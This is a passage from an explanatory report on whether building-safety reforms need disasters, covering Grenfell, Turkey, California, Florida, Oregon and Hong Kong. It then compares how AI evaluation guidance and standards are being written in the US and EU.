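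BRE also depended on the government, which may have affected what it reported. After the Garnock Court fire, it told the local council that the panels there had probably never met Class 0. Its later report to the department repeated much of the same text but did not mention Class 0. The inquiry thought that somebody had probably removed the references deliberately, but could not discover who or why. Martin, who had worked on that investigation, was by then dividing his time between BRE and the department, which was BRE's client.

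American manufacturers also pay accredited bodies for reports on their products, so the same conflict of interest exists in the United States. The risk is smaller if the laboratory must disclose every test it ran, including failures, and if a regulator can check what was in the wall, but neither safeguard worked in the British case.

### A legal requirement that nobody enforced

Burd and Martin told the inquiry they had believed that the regulations already prohibited ACM panels on tall buildings, because a wall covered in them could not adequately resist the spread of fire. They were probably right, since the inquiry's first report, in 2019, found that Grenfell's walls had broken this requirement. But the guidance in Approved Document B appeared to allow the panels, and Martin could not explain why.

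An inspector who followed the guidance would probably have let the panels through. To refuse them, the inspector would have had to understand that a Class 0 rating gave little information about the core, and then tell the builder that following the government's guidance was not enough. At Grenfell the council's inspectors approved the work, and the inquiry found that they had not properly scrutinised the design or the materials. Since the 1980s private companies had also been able to check building work for profit, so councils had to compete with them for customers.

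The law's wording made refusal harder. "Adequately" sets no numerical threshold, whereas a tornado shelter door in the United States must stop a plank of a given weight at a given speed. Flexible wording lets builders use new designs without waiting for a new edition of the rules, but it works badly when the inspectors know less about the product than the company selling it.

### What changed after the fire

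The government banned combustible materials from the external walls of tall residential buildings in December 2018, 18 months after the fire. For walls over 18 metres high, materials must now reach European class A2 and produce very little smoke and no flaming droplets. This is stricter than the A2 threshold that the department chose not to adopt in 2002. The government later banned metal panels with ordinary polyethylene cores on buildings of any height. The timing suggests that it took the fire to bring about reform, since officials had known enough to act 15 years before it.

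The Building Safety Act 2022 also created a Building Safety Regulator for England, which took over from councils and private inspectors in checking work on higher-risk buildings. These are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Builders need the regulator's approval before they start work and again before people move in. The regulator began inside the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, and became a separate body in January 2026. The government plans to turn it into a single regulator for construction, but needs another act of Parliament to do so.

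Closer checks by the regulator responsible for preventing another Grenfell have slowed the removal of dangerous cladding from existing towers. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reports that the regulator was taking 33 weeks to process approvals. The average wait for new buildings had fallen by 15 weeks since June 2025, according to the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), and the regulator was trying to achieve the same for cladding repairs.

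That removal is far from complete. The housing ministry (MHCLG) counts residential buildings at least 11 metres high that have, or had, unsafe cladding. These are the figures for the end of July 2026 from MHCLG's *Building Safety Remediation* (2026); the second and third rows are separate programmes within the total:

| Group | Buildings | Work finished | Under way | Not started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
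| All monitored buildings | 4,697 | 39% | 15% | 46% |
| High-rises with Grenfell-type ACM | 516 | 93% | 5% | 3% |
| Cladding Safety Scheme, for other unsafe cladding | 1,438 | 9% | 19% | 72% |

The most dangerous cladding is gone from nearly all the high-rises that had it, but about 104,000 homes are in buildings where work has not started. The ministry has not yet found every affected building and expects its programmes to cover 5,800 to 7,300. Nine years after the fire, contractors had finished work on between 25% and 32% of that expected total. The count of 4,697 buildings, which Loc describes as a growing backlog, includes finished buildings, and most of its increase in July came from better records of social housing.

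MHCLG puts the total cost of repairing the walls at £11.8 billion to £22.7 billion, with the government paying more than half. A stricter rule in 2002 would have made some new cladding more expensive but avoided a good part of this cost. In November 2026 a committee of MPs was taking evidence on a bill to speed up the repairs (Apps, 2026, *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*).

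The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists 30 of the inquiry's 61 recommendations as complete, and the government expects to finish the rest by the end of 2029. Only nine of the 28 recommendations for the construction industry are complete. The review of Approved Document B drew more than 500 responses, and the regulator expects to recommend changes by March 2027.

The ban and the new regulator address the weak classification and enforcement, at least for tall residential buildings. The government has done less about secrecy and dependence. The inquiry recommended requiring manufacturers to provide, on request, every test result behind a claim about fire performance. The UK government accepted this only in principle and was still considering responses to its proposals in September 2026. It rejected the inquiry's idea that the regulator should certify products itself,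 which it thought would create a new conflict of interest, and proposed licensing private certifiers instead. The manufacturer would presumably still pay the certifier, so a lot depends on whether the regulator is willing to revoke licences.

### Turkey's building amnesties

Turkey updated its modern earthquake code in 2018. That year its parliament also passed an amnesty for buildings that owners had put up before the end of 2017 without a permit or in breach of one. An owner declared the building, paid a fee based on its value and received a certificate that cancelled outstanding fines and demolition orders. No engineer had to inspect the building first. The law made earthquake resistance the owner's responsibility.

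On 6 February 2023 two large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and killed more than 50,000 people there. The head of the city planners' chamber in Istanbul said that about 75,000 buildings in the affected area had received amnesties. That figure does not show how many collapsed, or why. Some may have lacked only the right paperwork, and many buildings with proper permits fell too. But the state gave up a chance to find the weak ones when it collected the owners' names, addresses and money without checking the buildings. Days before the earthquakes, Turkish media reported that parliament was due to consider another amnesty.

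## Whether building reform comes only after disasters

England banned combustible cladding on tall blocks of flats only after the Grenfell fire, although its officials had known enough to act years earlier. Many building rules have a similar history, and it is easy to conclude that governments do nothing until enough people have died. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, call the idea that disasters bring about policy change the "disaster-reform hypothesis." It can mean three things:

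- Disasters sometimes cause reform.
- Disasters usually cause reform.
- Reform needs a disaster.

One good example is enough to show that disasters sometimes cause reform. Showing that they usually do requires counting the disasters, including those that changed nothing. A single reform without a disaster behind it disproves the claim that reform needs one. People often give evidence that disasters sometimes cause reform, then talk as if they had shown that reform needs a disaster. The difference matters because if reform did need a disaster, there would be little point in publishing a worrying test result before anyone got hurt.

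### What has to be ready beforehand

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some problems and ignore others that are just as bad. He described three mostly separate processes. Officials notice problems, specialists work out solutions, and elections and shifts in public mood change what politicians are willing to do. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so a solution usually has to exist before one opens. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who have pushed a solution for years and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

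Thomas Birkland applied this to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). In Birkland's fuller definition, an event can be a focusing event even if it only suggests that worse harm is possible. The public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials have little time to play the problem down, and previously ignored groups can get a hearing. But somebody has to use the opportunity. Birkland found that earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers who pressed Congress for better policy, while hurricanes had no comparable group.

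Malawi is a clear example of a disaster prompting the passage of a law that officials had mostly written years earlier. The government approved a draft disaster law in 2019 but did not enact it in time, so the bill had to go through the approval process again. It was stuck there until early 2023, when Cyclone Freddy struck. According to *Tracing the urbanisation of risk in Malawi*, amending, approving and enacting the bill then took only a few weeks.

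Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, reviewed Swiss flood regulations from 1848 to 2020, identified when the whole approach changed, and compared these points with the country's worst floods. They concluded that such a change required both a large flood and an influential group of officials, experts or interest groups that already wanted it, and that attention from the press and parliament mattered less.

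Switzerland floods often, which weakens the Swiss evidence that reform requires a disaster. If a country had a major flood exactly every ten years, about half of all reforms passed on random dates would come within five years after a flood. The study also counted only complete changes of approach, which are rare. A building code can become much safer through a series of small amendments, without such a change.

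Daniel Nohrstedt, who has led several of the main studies in this field, lists other conditions in *When do disasters spark transformative policy change and why*, an interview published by the Swedish disaster research centre CNDS. A new kind of disaster is more likely to start a debate than a familiar one. A disaster that strikes while politicians are busy with another crisis may get little attention. The argument afterwards can turn into a search for someone to blame, which makes officials defensive. By the time anyone carries out the reforms, the public has usually stopped paying attention and left the work to civil servants and other professionals.

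### Why famous reforms are misleading

If disasters lead to reform only when other conditions are also in place, most disasters should change very little. This is hard to see in histories of building codes, because historians usually start with a reform and look backwards for its cause, and they rarely write about disasters that led to no reform.

An invented example shows the size of the error. Suppose a researcher follows 200 cities for ten years:

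| | Reformed its code | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a disaster | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Had no disaster | 5 | 145 | 150 |

In this example, only 10 of the 50 disasters (20%) led to reform. Someone who studies only the 15 reforms may wrongly conclude that disasters usually bring reform, because 10 of them (67%) followed a disaster. The other five reforms happened in cities that had no disaster. Disasters still make reform six times as likely, raising its chance from 3.3% to 20%.

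A list of well-known reforms probably also overstates the share of reforms that followed disasters, because a reform that followed a terrible fire makes a better story than a quiet update to a city's code.

### Counting disasters instead of reforms

Nohrstedt and colleagues avoided this error by starting with the disasters. They used scores from the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations programme under which governments rated their own progress on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk, from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive). The scores cover the eight years from 2007 to 2015. For each of 85 countries, the team calculated two numbers:

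Policy change = average score in 2011–2015 − average score in 2007–2011

Disaster index = average harm in 2007–2011 / the country's long-term average

An index above 1 means the country had a worse few years than usual. The team calculated separate indexes for deaths, people affected, economic losses and the number of events. They worked out what was usual for each country from a database of 10,976 events going back to 1970.

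Countries with a high index did not improve more, as they should have if disasters usually caused reform. The correlations were very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, and this held across different kinds of hazard, income levels and baseline periods. Countries also varied widely. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their normal level, which in Japan's case included losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Chile then reported the second largest improvement of all 85 countries, while Japan reported none. In total, 63 countries reported some improvement, many of them without unusually bad disasters.

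This is good evidence against "usually," at least for national disaster policy in general, but much weaker evidence about building codes. None of the 22 scores measures a building code directly, so a country could adopt strict earthquake rules and barely change its average. Many such rules are also set below the national level, so when California or Florida rewrites its code, the average for the United States hardly changes.

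Four or five years is also a short time. Florida took almost ten years after Hurricane Andrew to put a statewide code into force, and a common set of earthquake rules for the whole United States took 29 years after the San Fernando earthquake. A study of this design would have counted both disasters as failures.

The scores could also hide real reforms, because officials rated their own countries and nobody outside verified the results, though the UN gave guidance and arranged peer review. The researchers argue that governments had little reason to inflate the scores because no money depended on them. They may be right, but a disaster could also lead an honest official to lower a score. An official who gave the country's flood defences a 4 may give them a 3 after seeing them fail, even if parliament has just passed a better law. Errors like this would push the correlation towards zero or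 below, where the researchers found it.

The study also counts small events as disasters. An event needed only 10 deaths or 100 people affected to enter the database, and few events of that size become focusing events in Birkland's sense. Australia's index for deaths was 2.94, almost three times its normal level, because of 21 deaths in storms and floods. The study therefore provides little evidence about the rare catastrophes that dominate the news for months, which are what people usually have in mind when they say that reform needs a disaster.

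A second study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), looked at cities, where building rules often take effect. It compared 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defences and evacuation plans. The number of deaths had almost no effect on how many measures a city took. Economic losses had an effect only in countries with stable politics and civil services that hire on merit. The researchers suggest that expensive disasters may mobilise powerful business interests, while victims' groups have less money and influence.

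Cities took more measures after recent disasters, but older disasters had no effect, which fits Kingdon's idea that the window for policy change closes. More frequent disasters were also associated with fewer measures against other hazards, so a city that keeps flooding may put off preparing for heat waves.

In the city study, cities reported their own measures without the dates they first adopted them, and the loss figures covered whole countries rather than individual cities. Nearly all the cities in politically stable countries were also in rich ones, so wealth may explain part of the result. Rich countries have more to lose in a disaster and more staff to write rules afterwards. The study also counted every measure equally, whether it was a new map or a new building code.

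A later review by Kirk, Ricart and colleagues (2025), *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 99 papers on disasters that affected farming, forestry and fishing, nearly all in developed countries, and found limited evidence of new laws. Britain passed a flood law in 2010 after severe floods in 2007, and Australia reformed its water law during a long drought. More often, governments reviewed their policies and changed little. Officials on the Colorado River wrote a drought plan in 2016, but the states stopped committing to it after the water level began to rise.

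One case in that review suggests a more encouraging reason why a disaster may not lead to reform, which is that earlier reforms already limit the damage. Drought in parts of the United States was more severe in the 1950s than in the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, yet it produced no major new laws. Farm programmes from the 1930s were already cushioning the damage. Similarly, a city with a good building code may come through an earthquake with little damage and have little to fix. A statistical study would not distinguish that city from one that failed to learn from the earthquake.

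### San Francisco, Long Beach and Miami

Three American disasters show what large datasets miss. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of April 1906 killed about 3,000 people and destroyed most of the city. The city still rebuilt quickly without an earthquake code, which would have been the country's first, so the number of deaths alone does not determine whether a code follows. San Francisco relied on a rule that buildings must withstand a wind pressure of 30 pounds per square foot, which engineers hoped would also help in an earthquake, and it later lowered that figure.

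Business leaders had reasons to talk about the fire instead of the earthquake. Any city can have a fire, and insurers paid for fire damage, but investors might avoid a city prone to earthquakes. Engineers also had no accepted way to calculate the force of an earthquake on a building. One of the first methods came from a committee of engineers that the Italian government appointed after an earthquake destroyed Messina in 1908. In Kingdon's terms, San Francisco had an enormous problem but no solution ready and no politicians who wanted one.

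The earthquake that struck Long Beach, California, on 10 March 1933 killed about 120 people, a small fraction of the toll in San Francisco, and destroyed 70 schools. It began just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were almost empty, but parents could work out what would have happened a few hours earlier. One month later, California passed the Field Act, which gave state officials the power to approve the design of new public schools and supervise their construction. The Riley Act, passed in May, required local governments to inspect new buildings and designers of most of them to allow for a sideways force of at least 2% of the building's weight.

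The solution existed before the 1933 earthquake. An earthquake had damaged Santa Barbara in 1925, and two years later the Uniform Building Code included optional earthquake rules in an appendix. Californian engineers had formed professional associations and were already arguing for compulsory rules. They learned little from the 1933 earthquake, but it made the legislature willing to listen to them. Even so, the Field Act mainly covered new construction, and California was still using older, unsafe school buildings in the 1970s.

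Hurricane Andrew hit the area south of Miami in August 1992. Dade County, which had enforced its building code poorly, tightened its rules within two years, but the rest of Florida kept its patchwork of local codes. The governor appointed a commission to study the codes in 1996, the legislature approved a single statewide code in 1998, and it took effect in March 2002. Andrew had bankrupted several insurers, and the surviving insurers had a strong financial interest in sturdier houses. This fits the finding that economic losses prompt governments to act more than deaths do.

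The statewide code appears to have worked. In *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done (2018) used insurance records from 2001 to 2010 to estimate its effect on windstorm losses. Their highest estimate was a 72% reduction, and they estimated savings of about $6 for every dollar of added construction cost. However, houses built after 2002 also had newer roofs than their neighbours, and the effect of newer roofs is difficult to separate completely from that of the code.

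But Andrew had not hit the whole state. After ten years of work on a statewide code, the legislature still exempted much of the Florida Panhandle, in the northwest, from the rules on protecting windows against flying debris, leaving people there with less protection than people in Miami. Legislators removed the exemption only after hurricanes struck the Panhandle in 2004 and 2005.

### Reform without a local disaster

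Western Oregon got stricter earthquake rules largely because geologists found evidence of past earthquakes. Until the 1980s, many geologists thought the fault off the coast of the Pacific Northwest might slip without causing great earthquakes, since nobody had recorded one there. In 1987 Brian Atwater of the US Geological Survey reported that marshes on the Washington coast had repeatedly sunk and been buried under tidal mud, as happens in great earthquakes. In 1996 Japanese researchers matched the most recent of these earthquakes to a tsunami that reached Japan in January 1700, and estimated the earthquake's magnitude at about 9.

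By 1994, before that date was known, the Uniform Building Code had moved western Oregon from seismic zone 2B to zone 3 because of earthquakes that no living person had felt. The change raised the zone factor, a multiplier in the formula for the design force, from 0.20 to 0.30, so an otherwise identical building had to resist 50% more force.

Disasters may also have played a part in this example. A moderate earthquake damaged the Oregon state capitol in March 1993, and millions of Americans had seen the damage from the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco on television. The area around Seattle was already in zone 3 because of damaging earthquakes in 1949 and 1965. Still, officials would not have learned from any of these events to prepare for a magnitude 9 earthquake. They needed the geologists for that. They also needed a code that already sorted places into zones, because changing a zone on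 a map is much easier than inventing an earthquake code.

Rules that come from research alone may also be easier to repeal. In 1995 Oregon barred most new schools, hospitals and fire stations from the part of the coast that a tsunami could flood. Coastal towns complained that the ban held back development, and in 2019 the legislature lifted it. The evidence for the danger had grown stronger since 1995, but there was still no local disaster in living memory.

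Tall timber buildings became legal without a disaster prompting the change. The ICC set up a committee on the subject in late 2015. Two years later, a federal laboratory burned full-size, furnished apartments made of mass timber, which consists of thick panels and beams made from layers of wood glued or fastened together. Code officials approved the committee's proposals in 2018, and the 2021 IBC allows mass timber buildings of up to 18 storeys, compared with an earlier limit of about six. In the tallest of these buildings, builders must cover all the timber with fire-resistant material.

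The timber change took about five years from the first committee meeting to the published code, less than half as long as the tornado loads took after Joplin. The tests helped, but so did the timber industry, which stood to gain a new market and could pay people to prepare the case. The concrete industry opposed it, but the change gave builders a new option that cost them nothing if they ignored it, and no home buyer had to pay more.

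Tall timber therefore shows that test results can change a code quickly when somebody profits from the change. It gives less reason to expect the same for a rule that costs builders money now to protect strangers later. Oregon is the better example of that kind of rule, but most of the others on record followed a disaster.

Small changes to building codes do not need a disaster. Committees routinely make technical improvements that few people outside the profession notice, and disasters cannot have prompted every change that the ICC considers for a new edition. The claim that reform requires a disaster is plausible only for large, expensive changes that an organised group opposes, and even there it has exceptions.

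### Hong Kong after the Tai Po fire

Hong Kong's deadliest fire since 1948 killed 168 people on 26 November 2025, when it spread through seven 31-storey towers at Wang Fuk Court, a housing estate in Tai Po district. Contractors were renovating the towers, which stood behind scaffolding and netting. Residents had complained about safety for more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026). A judge-led committee found that the complaints "fell into a vacuum" and that no department had taken responsibility for the problem.

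The committee thought a cigarette had probably started the fire. Netting that was not fire-retardant and foam boards over the windows helped it spread, and the boards also stopped residents from seeing the flames. Workers had replaced some staircase windows with movable panels for their own convenience, which let smoke into the escape routes, and the fire alarm was off. ABC News' *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026) reports that some registered professionals had signed official forms for a fee without doing any real work. The committee blamed the contractor and the consultant most, but said the deception succeeded because regulators relied on the companies' good faith.

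The government changed the technical rule first. *本港收緊棚架防護網防火標準* (陳, 2026), an article on the news site MetroHK, reports that the Buildings Department applied a new Chinese national standard for scaffold netting from 1 September 2026, nine months after the fire. The standard sets stricter limits on how long one type of net may keep burning. It already existed, so officials only had to adopt it. But the nets at Wang Fuk Court would have been a danger under the old rule too, and the new limits will help only if someone tests the nets that workers actually hang.

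Changes to enforcement have taken longer. The committee published its report on 29 October 2026, and the housing secretary resigned. The government then replaced the unit that had failed to supervise the renovation, according to Xinhua's *HKSAR gov't to push ahead with reforms to prevent repeat* (2026). China Daily's *HK tightens oversight of building repair work* (2026) reports that a new public body is due to start helping flat owners oversee repairs in January 2027, and that a database of repair projects and professionals is due in May or June. The government also plans to make bid rigging in construction a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

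The main change to building law has not reached the legislature yet. It would put major repair works in their own legal category, with fines of up to HK$3 million and up to three years in prison. In September the development secretary still aimed to submit the bill by the end of 2026, according to the news agency report *香港擬修例加強規管大型維修工程* (香港中通社, 2026). By 20 November the date had moved to January 2027, according to MetroHK's *政府擬修例規管大型樓宇維修工程* (陳, 2026). That delay is short, and submitting a bill 14 months after a fire is fast compared with most building reforms. But the legislature could still weaken the bill, and attention is likely to fade while legislators work through the details.

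A lot depends on the result, because about 21,000 private buildings in Hong Kong are more than 30 years old and will need major repairs. More than 500 buildings turn 50 each year, and owners redevelop fewer than 200. The conditions that made Wang Fuk Court dangerous will therefore recur at many other sites.

### Near misses and disasters elsewhere

Grenfell could have been a warning for Hong Kong, but two professors told the committee that eight years later the city's rules still dealt largely with fires that start indoors (Wong, 2026, *Wang Fuk Court fire result of 'systemic failure' in policy*). English officials had missed similar warnings, as cladding fires in Dubai and Melbourne before Grenfell had not led to a ban.

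Singapore reacted differently to the Tai Po fire. On 24 September 2026 its government announced that all scaffold netting outside buildings must be fire-retardant on projects awarded from 1 March 2027 (Wong, 2026, *Scaffold netting at new worksites in Singapore must be fire-retardant*). Officials had been reviewing early findings from Hong Kong (CNA, 2026, *Scaffold netting outside buildings must be fire-retardant from March 2027*), and they announced the rule a month before the Hong Kong committee published its report. So a disaster in another country can be enough to prompt reform. It probably helped that Singapore also has many high-rise flats, that the fix was simple, and that better netting costs little compared with a building project.

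Glaus and colleagues cite earlier research that found change more likely when a disaster is close, either geographically or in the kind of policy it concerns. Singapore was close to Hong Kong in both ways. Officials can also learn from a disaster elsewhere without admitting a mistake, because they did not cause it, while officials in Hong Kong had to investigate their own departments.

Near misses happen much more often than disasters, so they could in principle give much earlier warning. But people can take a near miss as either a warning or reassurance. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested how people respond to hazards such as hurricanes. People took fewer precautions after learning that earlier storms had done no harm, but more if the description stressed how close the damage had come. The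 cladding fire at Knowsley Heights in 1991 killed nobody, and officials could take that as reassurance. In Long Beach, most of the children also escaped harm because the schools were empty, but the ruined classrooms made it impossible to treat the outcome as a success.

Some near misses are kept from the public. In 1978 the engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a strong storm could bring down the 59-storey Citicorp tower in New York, which he had helped to design. Welders strengthened the joints at night and city officials knew about the repairs, but nobody told the people who lived and worked nearby. The story did not come out until 1995, so for 17 years other engineers could not learn from the mistake, and no code committee could consider whether its rules should have caught it.

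The cracked steel frames found after the Northridge earthquake were a near miss that led to a code change. The engineers who saw the cracks had colleagues on the code committees. The residents of Wang Fuk Court could see the foam boards on their windows and reported the danger for more than a year, but they had no such access to the people who write the rules.

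## How AI evaluations are being turned into standards

An AI researcher with a worrying test result has no obvious committee to take it to, unlike the engineers after the Northridge earthquake. Five groups write most of the technical texts on testing AI models: the US standards agency NIST, committees at the European standards bodies, their international counterparts, the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, and AI developers. Most of these texts cover how to run tests and manage risks. As of December 2026, no published official text sets a score that determines whether a developer may release a frontier model.

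### American guidance and an unpublished framework

NIST, which investigated the Joplin tornado, tests AI models through a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 the abbreviation had become CAISSI, and NIST was writing "SI," for super intelligence, instead of "AI."

The centre's first draft guide of 2026 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge." NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. In August it released a second draft, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks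 Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This method is useful to a hospital choosing software, but if two developers each design their own test, nobody can compare the results.

The third draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST released the draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

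All three documents are guidance. NIST's tests may gain some force through government purchasing. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. FEMA's shelter guidance became binding in a similar way, as a condition of a grant.

Private companies supply some of the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Meta, which develops AI models, had bought 49% of Scale the year before. DualChem may still be a good test, but the history of building codes suggests that someone with no stake in the results should check it.

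The White House has a separate, voluntary testing framework. On 3 August 2026 it announced that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns*). Days later the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for them. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly." The framework may well contain thresholds, but outsiders cannot challenge them without seeing them.

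### The European committees

Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the harmonised standards that support the EU's AI Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The European Commission then checks each finished standard against the law. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

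The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline for every major standard, partly because the AI Act did not become law until 2024, so the experts spent their first year working from a draft that was still changing.

A draft standard normally goes through an enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and then a second, formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure to speed this up, which they called exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, and that the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. Skipping the vote can save months, but it means publishing a standard with known objections unanswered. The committee that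 writes the American earthquake provisions, by contrast, has to resolve every negative vote before publication.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide high-risk AI systems. It does not seem to have used the shortcut, because its entry in CEN's catalogue, *Artificial intelligence*, lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it. That was 41 months after the request, and the Commission's part took about three of those months.

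Three other drafts did not reach the enquiry stage until May 2026:

- CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers how a provider identifies and controls risks.
- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, entered the enquiry stage eight months after its due date. It offers objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard against a vulnerability does its job, which makes it the closest of the group to a pass-or-fail test.
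- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on the logs that AI systems keep, entered that stage more than 15 months late.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The published ones include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. The Commission's request was about high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, so none of the four standards described here tests what a frontier model can do.

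ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies, moved faster, publishing the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so a company can be certified whatever its model scores on a virology test. The European committee wrote its own quality standard instead of adopting the international one. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the European draft had moved ahead of a joint international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still waiting for its ballot.

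### The Code of Practice and the developers' own rules

The EU needed something for general-purpose models before a harmonised standard would be ready, so the AI Act called for a code of practice by May 2025. In September 2024, the Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and close to 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others took part. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025. The Commission endorsed it three weeks later.

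The code took about ten months, while EN 18286 took more than three years. The code was probably faster mainly because the appointed experts read the comments and decided what to change, without having to win a vote of national standards bodies. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, an advantage most participants did not have.

The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must run state-of-the-art evaluations and say in advance what level of risk they would accept. The developer chooses that level, although the AI Office can question it.

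The developers put their answers in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. No outside body had to vote on the frameworks, so they appeared faster than the other texts and are easier to change. Anthropic had revised its framework to version 2.1 by March 2025.

National AI safety institutes have also written a joint text through their network, NAAIMES, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network discussed best practices in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) reported a preliminary consensus in February. The first guidance document was ready in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network finished it in seven months partly by leaving out the hardest subjects.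 The text (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

| Text | Request or start | Draft | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | May 2023 | Late 2025 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | May 2023 | May 2026 | Draft |
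| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | May 2023 | May 2026 | Draft; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | May 2023 | May 2026 | Draft; publication listed for May 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | September 2024 | November 2024 | Published July 2025 |
| NAAIMES best practices | December 2025 | February 2026 (preliminary consensus) | Published July 2026 |
| NIST guide to automated benchmarks | NIST's own initiative | Early 2026 | Comments closed in March 2026 |
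| NIST guide to designing evaluations | NIST's own initiative | August 2026 | Comments closed in October 2026 |
| NIST guide to measuring uplift | NIST's own initiative | November 2026 | Open for comments until February 2027 |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Companies' own initiative | None required | In use since 2023; companies revise them at will |

The texts finished most quickly needed agreement from the fewest people. They also tend to let the developer set the pass mark, or don't mention one.

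### From a virology test to an official text

The history of one biological evaluation shows where this process stops. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 beat expert virologists, appeared in April 2025. Anthropic used it, along with many other tests, to evaluate Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which small groups of people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial only assessed written plans, and it had so few participants that the margins of error were wide. Anthropic still considered results like this enough reason to release the model under its stricter protections, about a month after the virology test came out.

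The Code of Practice followed in July 2025. It requires signatories to assess the risk of biological weapons, but it does not name the virology test, set a score or limit uplift. NIST's draft on measuring uplift came 16 months later. Even a perfect final version would only help evaluators agree that a model multiplied people's scores by 2.5. Someone would still have to decide whether that increase is acceptable, and no published official text sets a limit.

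Earthquake engineers were in a similar position before they agreed on how to calculate the R factor, except that their committees could at least use their judgement to set a number in the code while they waited for a better method.

### What a binding test would need

The earthquake rules combine a measure of the hazard, a measure of how well the building copes with it, and a risk of collapse that somebody chose. A binding rule for dangerous AI capabilities would need the same three things. The hazard is what people could do with an unprotected model. The safeguards are the filters and refusals that stop them. An invented example shows how the parts would fit together:

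Attackers who try to use the model each year: 1,000

Share who get past the safeguards: 1%

Extra chance of success for each of those attackers: 9 in 100,000

Added risk = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.00009 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100 a year

Uplift trials provide some evidence about the third number, though they measure plans and test answers rather than attacks. Attempts to break the safeguards provide some evidence about the second. The first is mostly guesswork, and if it is ten times too low, the result is also ten times too low. Seismologists also estimate rare events, but they have fault measurements and centuries of earthquake records.

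The last step, deciding whether a risk is tolerable, is political. A risk of 1 in 1,100 a year might be tolerable for an attack that harms a few people and far too high for one that starts a pandemic. The decision also depends on how much the model helps everyone else, including vaccine researchers.

### A proposal for statistical certification

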